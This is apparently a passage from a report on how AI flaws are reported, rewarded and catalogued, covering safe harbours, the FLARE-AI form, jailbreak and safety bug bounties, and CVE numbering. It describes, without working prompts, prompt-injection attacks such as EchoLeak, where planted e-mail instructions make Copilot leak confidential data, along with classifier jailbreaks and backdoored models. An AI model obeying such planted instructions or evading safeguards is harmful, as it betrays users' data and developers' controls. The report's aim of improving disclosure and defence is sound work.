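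The trial also supports the common objection that outside reports take a long time to assess. McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a scientific argument that needs a small peer review. The panel made quick checks first and sent most reports back at that stage, most often because the finder had demonstrated one instance of a known type of failure without showing a pattern. McGregor and colleagues suggest filtering reports by each person's record on a bounty platform. This would save staff time and may become more tempting as machine-written reports multiply, but it would work against a pharmacist who has never filed a report before.

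### Protecting the person who reports

Cattell and colleagues concentrated on how to judge a report. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper, focuses more on protecting people who report flaws and getting their reports to everyone affected. Longpre and Appel summarise its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Evaluators would fill in a standard flaw report that includes most of the items in the pharmacist's table. Developers would pay "flaw bounties" and adopt legal wording that protects good-faith research. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to the organisations that need them.

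The legal wording addresses a problem the pharmacist faced when she typed 100 questions by hand. Terms of service often forbid automated data collection or "reverse engineering", and a company could read these clauses broadly enough to cover ordinary testing. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a safe harbour, in which the company publishes rules of engagement for testers and commits not to take legal action without evidence that a tester broke them. With suitable rules, the pharmacist could have used a script to test thousands of questions.

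More than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour in an open letter in March 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report compares the safe harbour to the protection that outside cybersecurity testers already receive, and predicts that it would produce more evidence about AI risks.

One company's safe harbour doesn't bind prosecutors or a second company whose model is part of the same product. A promise not to sue also doesn't stop the company from closing the tester's account, unless the wording rules that out too. If the company's rules are narrow, much useful testing will be unprotected. Anonymity can help in these cases. Longpre and Appel recommend a reporting channel that lets finders stay anonymous while they answer the developer's questions. Many companies provide only a single e-mail address, which doesn't support this.

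Flaw bounties would extend bug bounties to flaws in safety and trustworthiness, so the pharmacist could be eligible for payment even though the flaw she found involves no attacker. HackerOne, a co-author of the paper, runs a bounty platform and has a commercial interest in this proposal.

### When other developers have the same flaw

The pharmacist still has to deal with Alder, the other assistant that gave doses in Welsh. A flaw is transferable if it also affects other developers' models or products. Software companies can share a flaw because they use the same faulty component, but two AI developers' models can have the same flaw without sharing any code, perhaps because they were trained on similar data. Longpre and Appel expect it to be difficult to list everyone who would benefit from a report, because some uses of models in products are undisclosed.

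The pharmacist should tell the developers of Larch and Alder, and the pharmacy chain whose app seems to use Larch. At present she has to do that work herself. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients don't pass reports on by default, so a finder may need to complete a separate form for each company. A developer that passed reports on would spend staff time helping a rival. Longpre and Appel say that many researchers report a flaw to only one developer or don't report it at all.

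The Disclosure Coordination Center would receive standard reports and route them to affected developers, data providers and the sites that host models, much as CERT/CC does for software. This would relieve finders of the work, but someone would have to fund the center, and its staff would have to find out which products use which models.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients and is more serious for a transferable flaw. If Larch's developer announces its repair two months before Alder's developer finishes, anyone who reads the announcement can try Welsh questions on Alder in the meantime. An attacker gains little from a dosing flaw, so the danger in that case is modest, but announcing a jailbreak too early could expose every other model it works on. A coordinator can reduce the risk by sending the full prompts only to developers who need them for a repair, and a general description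 to everyone else.

### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, their common reporting form, partly to spare finders this repeated work. They began by comparing 12 existing or proposed reporting systems from AI developers, security bodies and databases of AI failures. OpenAI's form on the Bugcrowd platform had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three, those of Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database, accepted anonymous reports. Eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations. The team accessed the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed.

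Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, bounty platforms, universities and government bodies. People who find flaws wanted a short form, because a long one would discourage reports, but the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on them.

FLARE-AI is meant to suit both groups by adapting its questions to earlier answers. It has six required fields and can expand to about 30. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers help sort the report into one of four types: incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The pharmacist would answer no to all three, so her report would be about a hazard, which is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.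 She could skip the questions about attackers.

When she selects Larch, the form displays links to policies that the flaw may violate. Longpre and colleagues changed this section's heading from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" after hearing that the original sounded as if the person reporting was admitting wrongdoing.

By default, FLARE-AI stores no reports on its server. The pharmacist can download her finished report and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list and have FLARE-AI deliver it. Because the report is in a structured format that other software can read, FLARE-AI can suggest Larch's developer as a recipient once she names Larch. FLARE-AI can also convert reports into formats that CERT/CC and other organisations use.

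The evidence about FLARE-AI in use comes from trials of early versions, in which security researchers reported real flaws they had found earlier. Their feedback led to improvements such as an "unknown" option for people who can't identify a model. Several organisations have also committed to connecting their own systems to FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues leave the form's effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. Sending each report to several places could increase the total work, because every recipient may assess it separately. Longpre's team consulted mainly people from North American and European organisations, so the form may suit finders elsewhere less well.

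Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting information about unrepaired flaws creates a target for attackers. Storing nothing centrally removes one target, but each recipient still holds a copy of the report.

Possessing or sending child sexual abuse material can be a crime, even for someone reporting the model that produced it, so these reports need different treatment. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this in its form, though Google directed people to a separate channel for illegal content. FLARE-AI blocks these reports and directs the finder to specialised authorities. Child-safety experts had suggested also accepting a limited report that identified the model and the type of failure but contained no prompts or images. Blocking the report entirely protects the finder and the recipients, but the developer may then learn of the flaw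 only if an authority tells it.

### What developers tell one another

Developers can also warn each other directly. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about AI risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains the agreement's terms. Members can share jailbreaks and other exploitable flaws, threats to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use what they learn only for specified safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing their own models. The Forum also created legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

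The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that these had helped improve their models' safety. It provides no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many flaws the members shared or how quickly. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that three members were using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. OpenAI confirmed that it was involved. The members have a common commercial interest in stopping copying, so their cooperation on it is weak evidence that they also share flaws that would embarrass them or help a rival.

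Forum members' defences remain uneven, whatever they share with each other. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests in which FAR.AI, a security research non-profit, combined publicly documented jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI found broad jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI is outside the Forum, but Google's AI laboratory is a member. The tests don't show whether other members had shared effective defences with Google, or whether Google had them and chose not to use them.

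So far the Forum has tested sharing only among its members, though it plans to include other leading AI companies. The pharmacist's report probably wouldn't qualify, because the agreement focuses on the most serious risks of advanced models. The Forum also warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report an incident. Laws meant to get more information from developers could therefore reduce this sharing.

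A broader exchange exists only as a draft. In August 2026, an alliance of more than 120 organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, anyone affected would receive prompt notice, and no single vendor could control the findings. Reports of near misses could be particularly useful because organisations rarely publish them. But the draft concentrates on security incidents within organisations, so the pharmacist would still have to contact Alder's developer herself.

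## Paying for reports through AI bug bounties

The pharmacist spent her own time on 100 questions, and Larch's developer paid her nothing. Bug bounties pay only for reports that meet published conditions. Those conditions influence which flaws people look for, so they affect any statistic drawn from the reports. A company setting up a bounty has to decide which flaws to pay for, who may take part, how much proof to require, what to pay and what finders may publish.

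Bounties for AI flaws that can cause harm without an attacker go back to at least 2021, when Twitter held a contest to find bias in its picture-cropping algorithm. It released the code and offered a few thousand dollars in prizes. The winner showed that the algorithm favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Entrants could run the algorithm on as many pictures as they liked, a freedom that people who test commercial chat assistants today rarely have. Most of the bounty money now on offer is for flaws that an attacker could use.

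### Which flaws earn money

OpenAI has paid for reports of ordinary software vulnerabilities in its products through a security bounty on Bugcrowd since April 2023. An earlier version of the rules excluded issues with the content of prompts and answers unless they also had a security effect that staff could verify.

OpenAI (2026) filled part of this gap in March 2026 with a public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts some abuse and safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities. Staff can move reports between this programme and the security bounty. Many of the listed problems concern agents, AI systems that take actions for a user, such as browsing websites. A finder could earn money by showing that text written by an attacker makes someone's agent leak private data. The list also includes ways to extract OpenAI's proprietary information and evade account bans, which mainly harm the company.

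OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, such as a prompt that makes a model use rude language or repeat information that anyone can easily find with a search engine. OpenAI may still pay for an unlisted flaw if the report shows a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward of $7,500 is for serious, consistently reproducible problems, and the report must recommend steps or mitigations.

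That last requirement is hard for outsiders to meet. The pharmacist could show that Larch gave dangerous doses, but she couldn't have known that a filter was failing to recognise Welsh. Someone reporting that a model habitually flatters users would find it even harder, because the likely fix is retraining, and only the developer can judge what that would change.

Developers do pay for jailbreaks on the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, its term for a jailbreak that works broadly and reliably. The jailbreak must get past Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for screening conversations, and obtain detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Anthropic shares the questions only with accepted participants and pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers are.

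OpenAI's similar programme for biology, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, required a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions from a new chat without setting off the moderation system. A fixed set of questions makes it much easier to decide whether a jailbreak is broad because everyone takes the same test, and the developer can repeat the test after a repair. However, the result applies only to those questions, and a technique that fails on one of them could still help an attacker with other subjects.

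Anthropic also invites reports of cyber jailbreaks, which get Fable 5 to help with hacking that its safeguards should block. Quartz reported the plan in July 2026, when the company was preparing to restore access to the model. Anthropic then opened the programme on HackerOne and published a detailed list of what its classifiers should block. They should always block help with ransomware and data theft. For now they should also block help with exploit development, penetration testing and other companies' bug bounties, because Anthropic can't yet restrict it to people with permission to do this work.

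The list lets a researcher check whether an answer breaks a rule before reporting it. Some cases are still unclear because Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin, including some searches for vulnerabilities that other models could find. A prompt that gets one of these requests through bypasses the classifier but gives an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic proposes a severity scale to distinguish such cases from dangerous ones. Its announcement of the programme didn't include reward amounts, so a researcher deciding whether to spend a month on Fable 5 couldn't tell from it what a success would earn.

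Google opened a separate reward programme for its AI products in October 2025. It offered up to $20,000, before bonuses, for attacks that make a product take harmful actions in a user's account, but it excluded jailbreaks. Mozilla's 0DIN, which started in 2024, buys reports about other companies' models and accepts jailbreaks. 0DIN can pay once for a jailbreak that works on several models and tell their developers about it. It can't repair those models itself, so its payment doesn't show that anyone has fixed the flaw.

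### Who may take part and what they may publish

The programmes with the largest rewards for jailbreaks admit only people whom the developer has approved.

| Programme | Entry | Top reward | What finders may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | Open | $100,000 before bonuses | Details, once OpenAI gives permission |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Open | $7,500 | As for the security bounty |
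| OpenAI's biology bounty | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 | No prompts, answers or findings |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they took part |

Developers have a good reason to restrict entry to the biology programmes, because a successful report contains a working method for obtaining dangerous information and may contain the information itself. But the restriction also excludes people who have an unusual idea and no record in the field. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic accepts only applicants who can demonstrate relevant experience.

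Approved testers gain some protection. Anthropic gives them free access to a copy of its latest model and classifiers for authorised testing, so they don't risk their own accounts. OpenAI's earlier rules also offered a safe harbour for research on model behaviour, even though this research could not earn a bounty.

The secrecy lasts much longer than in ordinary coordinated disclosure. Under its earlier rules, OpenAI aimed to authorise publication of a software vulnerability within 90 days of the report. Anthropic forbids participants in its biology bounty from publishing a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem, but it may use or publish their submissions indefinitely. Withholding a prompt is sensible if it still works on other models, but a complete ban also prevents finders from saying that a flaw existed, when they reported it and how long the repair took, which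 outsiders need to know to measure AI flaws.

The CVE Program's August 2026 clause on publication limits suggests a way to soften such bans. AI developers could keep their secret programmes and also offer a channel without a non-disclosure agreement for people who would rather publish than be paid.

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre issued advice on disclosing ways to bypass AI safeguards. The advice builds on software vulnerability disclosure and supports programmes that invite outside reports, with or without payment. It recommends that developers define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Dealing with known weaknesses first also saves money, because the developer avoids paying outsiders to report them.

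### How often the flaw must recur

Bounties usually require finders to show that a problem is repeatable. Anthropic pays nothing for a security report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the problem. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty sets a numerical threshold for one category, in which an attacker's text hijacks an agent. The behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts to make, although the number matters a great deal.

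Suppose each attempt at an attack independently has a 50% chance of success. A finder would see seven or more successes in ten attempts about 17% of the time, but 15 or more in 20 attempts only about 2% of the time. Seven out of ten and 15 out of 20 are similar percentages, but only the longer test is good evidence that the true success rate is above half.

OpenAI accepts a success rate of exactly half, so an analyst has no reason to reject a report of seven successes in ten attempts. A bigger problem is that short tests can make a weak flaw appear to qualify. An attack with a true success rate of 30% will succeed at least five times in about 15% of ten-attempt tests. If a finder runs five such tests and submits only the best, the chance of a qualifying result rises to about 56%. Short tests can also exclude flaws that should qualify. An attack with a true success rate of 50% will succeed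 fewer than five times in about 38% of ten-attempt tests.

Triage staff can reduce both errors by publishing the number of attempts in advance and asking for every result. They should then run their own set of attempts and judge the flaw on that, since the finder may have chosen which results to send. Twenty attempts are enough to settle the clear cases. If the result is close to half, staff can extend the test to 100 attempts. An attack that works 40% of the time would reach the threshold in only about 3% of tests of that length. No practical number of attempts will settle a case that is almost exactly at the threshold. Staff who get nine successes out of 20 where the finder got 12 shouldn't conclude that the finder exaggerated.

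The threshold is also a poor guide to danger because attackers can try repeatedly. If a malicious e-mail hijacks an assistant 10% of the time, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 20 has about an 88% chance of at least one success. An attacker with thousands of targets can expect to hijack some of them by sending each a single e-mail. The 50% rule keeps the analysts' workload manageable and spares them arguments over rare failures, but a developer that uses it still needs another channel for reports of serious flaws that occur less often.

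### What the price does

In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its security bounty. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that for vulnerabilities rated medium, high or critical, the middle of the reward range is now on average more than four times what it was. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a basic reward of $30,000. The ceiling for exceptional findings stayed at $100,000, but bonuses can take the total to about $172,000. The increase applies to ordinary security vulnerabilities, so it widens the gap with the Safety Bug Bounty, which pays at most $7,500. A researcher with the skills for both now has much more reason to look for conventional bugs.

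The bonuses multiply one another. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a factor of 1.30 for a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The remaining factor, for a researcher in the highest loyalty tier, works out at 1.15:

100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 171,925

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* describes another of OpenAI's examples, which the same factors explain. An attack that takes over a ChatGPT account with one click would once have earned $6,500 and could now earn $51,577. The higher basic reward multiplies the payment by 4.6, and the bonuses multiply it by a further 1.7. Both examples are illustrations, and OpenAI hasn't said that it has paid either sum.

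Two researchers could therefore receive $30,000 and $51,577 for equally serious vulnerabilities, because the second participates regularly and wrote a better report about a newer feature. If the average payout were used to track severity, it would partly reflect how regularly researchers participate and how new the features are. The bonus for new features also draws researchers away from old ones. If reports about an old feature then decline, it is most likely because fewer people are looking at it.

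OpenAI will also pay the difference to anyone who received a smaller reward in the 30 days before the announcement. This is fair to people who reported promptly. Without it, researchers who expect rewards to rise could profit by holding a vulnerability back, which would leave users exposed for longer.

Prices for jailbreaks have risen as well. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2024, when it gave invited testers access to an unreleased safety system. Its maximum is now more than twice that. OpenAI (2026) raised its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026 and made the programme permanent. These increases may mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, but developers would also pay more if a successful jailbreak had become more dangerous, or if they were competing for the same few experts.

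### What a count of reports measures

OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, and 409 a year later, according to ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty Program to Address AI Abuse Risks*. That is about 9 submissions a month in the programme's first two years and about 17 a month in the third.

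The increase does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's products became less secure. The company raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 at the start of that third year, and it kept releasing new products to examine. More researchers may also have joined, or the same researchers may have used better tools. Any of these changes could raise the count even if OpenAI's engineers were making fewer mistakes. The figures do show that outsiders kept finding vulnerabilities worth paying for.

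The number of successful attacks is more informative when the organisers also report how hard people tried. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a contest in which 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with a protected model, nearly 900 each on average. To win, they had to get past the safeguards at eight levels. Four teams succeeded and shared $55,000. Without the number of participants and exchanges, readers could hardly tell how strong the safeguards were, because four teams might also have succeeded if only a handful of people had tried.

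A developer could report the contest's result as four winning teams or as at least six jailbreaks. One team used a universal jailbreak for every level, another used a nearly universal technique, and the other two each used several separate jailbreaks. The CVE Program counts vulnerabilities separately if they can be fixed independently, but nobody has an equally clear rule for deciding whether two prompts use the same jailbreak.

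Low counts are just as hard to interpret. If OpenAI's $50,000 reward remains unclaimed for a year, the safeguards may be excellent, or the approved testers may have spent their time on better-paid work. The non-disclosure agreement may also prevent outsiders from learning whether anyone has claimed the reward.

### The cost of finding a flaw

Testers can also measure how much money it takes to find a flaw. FAR.AI did this in July 2026 when it tested leading models by combining publicly documented jailbreak techniques. It found a broad jailbreak for about $58 in one case and about $278 in another, but spent over $14,200 on a search that found nothing. This measure has an advantage over a bounty count because it includes the effort spent on failed searches. Vassilev advises developers to try to make each new attack more expensive, and they can use this measure to check whether the cost goes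 up.

The gap between $278 and $14,200 is large enough to be informative, but the gap between $58 and $278 may be luck. Suppose each figure comes from a single search and every dollar spent has the same small chance of success. A search that succeeds after $58 is consistent with an average cost from about $16 to about $2,300. For $278, the range is about $75 to $11,000. These ranges overlap too much to safely rank the models on these results. Under the same assumptions, spending $14,200 without success suggests the average cost is at least about $4,700. Repeating each search several times would narrow the ranges considerably.

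These figures also apply only to one way of searching. Someone with a new idea may quickly jailbreak a model that resists every published technique, possibly at almost no cost. If a developer halved its prices, the cost of the same search would fall without any change in the safeguards, so a comparison over time should also give the number of attempts. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, the cost of finding it no longer matters, because everyone else can copy it for almost nothing.

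Despite these limits, if a test has a stated budget, a tester can repeat it on the next model with the same budget and methods and compare the results. A bounty lacks this control because participants decide what to try and when to stop.

### Machine-written reports

Language models have made it much easier to produce something that looks like a vulnerability report. A person can ask a chatbot to find a problem in a program and submit the answer without understanding or checking it. The report may describe a plausible mistake in code that doesn't exist. An analyst can spend hours disproving a report that took a minute to produce.

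curl, a free program that many other products use to transfer data, shows how badly this can affect a small team. More than 15% of the reports to its bounty had once turned out to be real vulnerabilities. That share fell below 5%, and the project stopped paying for reports in January 2026. To get 15 real vulnerabilities at the old rate, its maintainers had to read about 100 reports. At the new rate they would have to read at least 300, of which about 285 would be worthless.

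Larger companies have changed their rules too. Apple capped submissions, and GitHub restructured its bounty. OpenAI now adds a 15% bonus for a reproducible proof, which rewards people who check their work. Clubic notes, however, that the company hasn't presented the higher rewards as a response to machine-written reports. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI's engineers also use its models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. This could make false reports easier to reject.

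Most of this evidence comes from conventional software. The problem may be worse for AI flaws in one respect, because a chatbot can invent a convincing transcript of another chatbot misbehaving. But a developer can test many such claims automatically by sending the reported prompt to its model 20 times and counting how often the misbehavior recurs. This works well for a jailbreak with a fixed set of questions. It helps less with a hijacked agent, where an analyst may have to rebuild the websites and accounts involved, or with a claim of bias that depends on hundreds of conversations.

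Any trend in the number of reports received is now very difficult to interpret. In curl's case, the total could triple while the number of real vulnerabilities stayed the same. Counting only confirmed reports removes the false ones, but confirmed reports can still increase while the software stays the same, because models help skilled people find real vulnerabilities faster. Caps and closures reduce the number of reports. A fall in reports after curl ended its bounty would have been the intended result of that decision and would not have shown that curl had become safer.

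Developers could make the figures more useful by publishing the number of reports received, the number confirmed and the number of distinct flaws behind them, along with the date of every change to prices, scope or entry rules. Outsiders could then compare periods in which the rules stayed the same. OpenAI changed the rules of its security bounty in November 2026, so a jump in reports after that date would be unsurprising.

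## Giving AI flaws identifiers and recording them in databases

Before a developer can publish how many distinct flaws its bounty reports cover, it needs a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw. In software security, the CVE Program sets this rule for the CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) that assign CVE IDs. With AI, companies disagree about which flaws qualify for an ID, and the rule for separating flaws can produce different results for the same behaviour.

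### How a CNA decides

A CNA first has to decide whether a problem is a vulnerability, which must have a security impact. If the product's maker considers something a vulnerability, other CNAs should normally agree. A CNA that can't decide after an honest effort should assign a number anyway, so that people can refer to the problem. These rules let CNAs assign numbers more freely than the definition of a vulnerability suggests.

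A CNA also can't assign an identifier to a vulnerability that nobody has disclosed or expects to disclose. This rule alone would keep most jailbreaks from the biology bounties off the list, because their finders aren't allowed to publish them.

The CNA then decides how many IDs to assign. According to NIST, the main test is whether the bug can be fixed independently of others. If one mistake causes a problem only in combination with another, the two count as one vulnerability. A CNA that isn't sure whether two problems are independent should assign a single ID.

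Under another rule, products that are vulnerable because they rely on a second product share one ID if there is no secure way to use that second product. If there is a secure way, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own ID. Spring and colleagues cite CVE-2004-2761, which covers the broken MD5 algorithm, as a precedent for giving an ID to a weakness in an algorithm.

Suppose 30 companies build e-mail assistants on the same language model, and every assistant follows instructions hidden in messages. A CNA would assign 30 IDs if it believes that companies can use the model securely, for example by requiring the user's approval before anything leaves the company, and one ID if it believes that they cannot. The rules favour separate IDs when the CNA is unsure, but the total still depends on an engineering judgement that experts could reasonably dispute.

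Jailbreaks usually fail the earlier test. The CVE Program advises CNAs not to treat a bypass of "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, and a classifier that screens requests fits this description. The rules make exceptions when the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. For example, a mistake that made a classifier skip every message longer than 10,000 words could qualify, but a failure to recognise a cleverly worded request probably would not.

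One bypass of a machine-learning filter did receive an identifier, CVE-2019-20634. Proofpoint's e-mail filter put its scores in message headers, which let attackers train a copy of the filter's model and use it to design messages that would get through. The flaw might still qualify for an identifier today, since exposing the scores was a specific mistake. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* reported no other known entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) about a vulnerability in a machine-learning model as of September 2022. It overlooked at least Apple's Face ID vulnerability, CVE-2019-8760, so even specialists can easily miss such entries.

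### What OpenAI and NVIDIA would number

In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) published its policy for assigning CVE IDs as a CNA for its own products. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with model behaviour, which people can report through separate channels. OpenAI generally assigns IDs to exploitable, important vulnerabilities in software it distributes, such as an app that users have to update, but not to those on its own servers. The policy also covers only vulnerabilities discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so those its staff find in routine work may never receive IDs.

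Customers can't install a fix on OpenAI's servers, which is a reasonable argument for not giving server-side vulnerabilities CVE IDs. But the CVE Program recommends disclosing any vulnerability that could cause significant harm and giving it an ID, even if nobody outside the company needs to act. OpenAI's policy doesn't clearly break this rule, because the rule is a recommendation and the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. Still, because the policy leaves out server-side vulnerabilities, a short list of CVE IDs for ChatGPT would be weak evidence that it is secure.

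NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives a broader argument against assigning CVE identifiers to models. NVIDIA argues that a model only turns inputs into outputs according to its training, and that attackers succeed because the surrounding application allows unlimited queries, reveals too much in its answers or fails to filter hostile text. It compares the model to a database in an SQL injection attack. The database runs the query correctly, and the fault lies in the application that passed it on.

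NVIDIA proposes asking two questions about any suggested CVE ID for a model. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property? Is the problem specific to this model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it? NVIDIA expects the answer to both to be no in almost all cases, because any model that people can query freely is open to the same kinds of attack.

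The argument works well for e-mail assistants, whose makers can limit what an assistant sends, but less well for a model that has memorised personal data. NVIDIA wants companies to deal with such leaks at the system level and mentions differential privacy as a remedy, but developers usually apply differential privacy while training the model. If the model is open-weight, an attacker can also query a downloaded copy without going through any application. The SQL comparison is also imperfect, because language models can't separate a user's text from commands as dependably as databases can.

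NVIDIA allows one exception, for models that an attacker has backdoored by tampering with their training data, so that a hidden trigger makes them misbehave. A backdoored model is a particular file that users can identify and replace, much like a faulty version of a program. The CVE Program's rules also permit a CVE ID for a product that someone has modified to make it malicious. Even for backdoored models, NVIDIA thinks that checking where data and models come from will often work better than assigning a CVE ID.

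The CVE Program has tried to give CNAs common guidance, and its AI working group was drafting a document in January 2025, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The group had also asked its members which cases should get a CVE number, and the Board heard later that month that the results were "surprisingly mixed". By October the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It covered prompt injection and bugs in the software that loads models. The group told the Board that most problems arise in applications, which is close to NVIDIA's view.

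Board members were still discussing whether to issue the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and the CVE Program doesn't appear to have published it since. The program's rules, as revised in August 2026, contain no separate test for AI, so each CNA still has to decide for itself how the general rules apply.

### The case for numbering models too

Spring and colleagues argue that a CVE ID could connect researchers who study weaknesses in machine learning with the staff who run systems that depend on it, two groups that rarely communicate. Scanning tools identify the version of each program on a network and look up its known vulnerabilities, so a flawed model without a CVE ID is unlikely to appear in the results.

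Zafran's *No CVE No Problem The Dangerous Blind Spot in AI Security* similarly argues that when every researcher describes the same data poisoning attack differently, defenders find it harder to write detection rules, design mitigations and set deadlines for repair. Zafran sells tools for managing vulnerabilities and would benefit from having more vulnerabilities listed, but the problem it describes is real.

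The case for assigning identifiers to AI flaws is strongest for open-weight models. The CVE Program recommends an ID for any vulnerability that requires action or a risk assessment by someone other than the supplier. If researchers find a backdoor in an open-weight model, each company that runs a copy has to learn of the problem, check whether it has the affected file and decide what to do. Software customers use CVE IDs for this purpose. The case is weaker for hosted models because the developer makes the repair.

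*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) reports 312,868 security-related discussions about AI projects on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. The discussions were identified using keywords and a trained text classifier. Fewer than 0.1% had CVE IDs, so anyone who reads only the CVE List will miss most of what developers say about AI security. This figure doesn't measure the share of vulnerabilities that lack IDs, because many discussions may concern the same bug and some may concern problems that turn out not to be vulnerabilities.

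### Two flaws with public numbers

EchoLeak was a prompt injection vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's e-mails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an e-mail containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the e-mail, follow the instructions and put confidential information in a web address that the employee's browser loaded automatically, without a click.

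Researchers at Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June, the day Aim Labs released its account. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Customers had nothing to install, but Microsoft had announced in 2024 that it would assign CVE numbers to critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act. Under OpenAI's policy, a similar leak from ChatGPT would generally not get a CVE number.

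The attack defeated several protections in turn, including a classifier meant to catch prompt injection and a filter for external links. Microsoft could probably have improved each one separately, but it assigned one ID to the whole attack route. That is a sensible reading of the rules, because the data leaked only when all the protections failed. The ID names the application, Copilot, as NVIDIA would want. As with the invented e-mail assistant, closing this route doesn't show that the underlying weakness is gone.

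The CERT/CC note on classifiers that Spring and colleagues used in their thought experiment is at the other extreme. CERT/CC published it on 19 March 2020 under its own number, VU#425163. The note describes the weakness mathematically. Training a neural network to classify inputs means looking for parameters θ that make the average error as small as possible:

θ* = argmin E[L(f(θ, x), y)]

Here x is an input such as a photograph, y is its correct label, f is the model and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. Gradient descent finds parameters θ̂ that are good enough without being the best possible. An attacker can then find an altered input x′ for which

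|x − x′| < ε, f(θ̂, x) = y and f(θ̂, x′) = y′

The attacker chooses the wrong label y′ and can change the input by at most ε. CERT/CC calls ε arbitrary, but it can't be arbitrarily small. A network's scores change gradually as its input changes, so a small enough change won't alter the label unless the input is on the border between two labels. Researchers usually pick an ε small enough that people barely notice the difference.

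In the cases CERT/CC knew of, finding an altered input that fools a model took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers. Researchers had used specially made glasses to fool face recognition, and stickers on a closed road to make a Tesla change lanes. CERT/CC knew of no practical solution. Training a model on altered inputs makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee that they will fail, and several other proposed defences fail once the attacker knows about them.

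The entry contains little that a company could use to check its own systems. Because it lists no product, CERT/CC notified no vendors. The severity fields are blank, so the page displays a score of 0, which a careless reader could take to mean the problem is harmless. CERT/CC last updated the page in June 2020.

VU#425163 still gives people a way to refer to the weakness. CERT/CC's numbers can cover problems outside the scope of the CVE Program, so they may suit flaws that belong to a whole class of models. But a tally of entries would count this weakness the same as EchoLeak, which affects a single product, even though it affects an unknown and probably enormous number of systems.

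### Rewordings and successors

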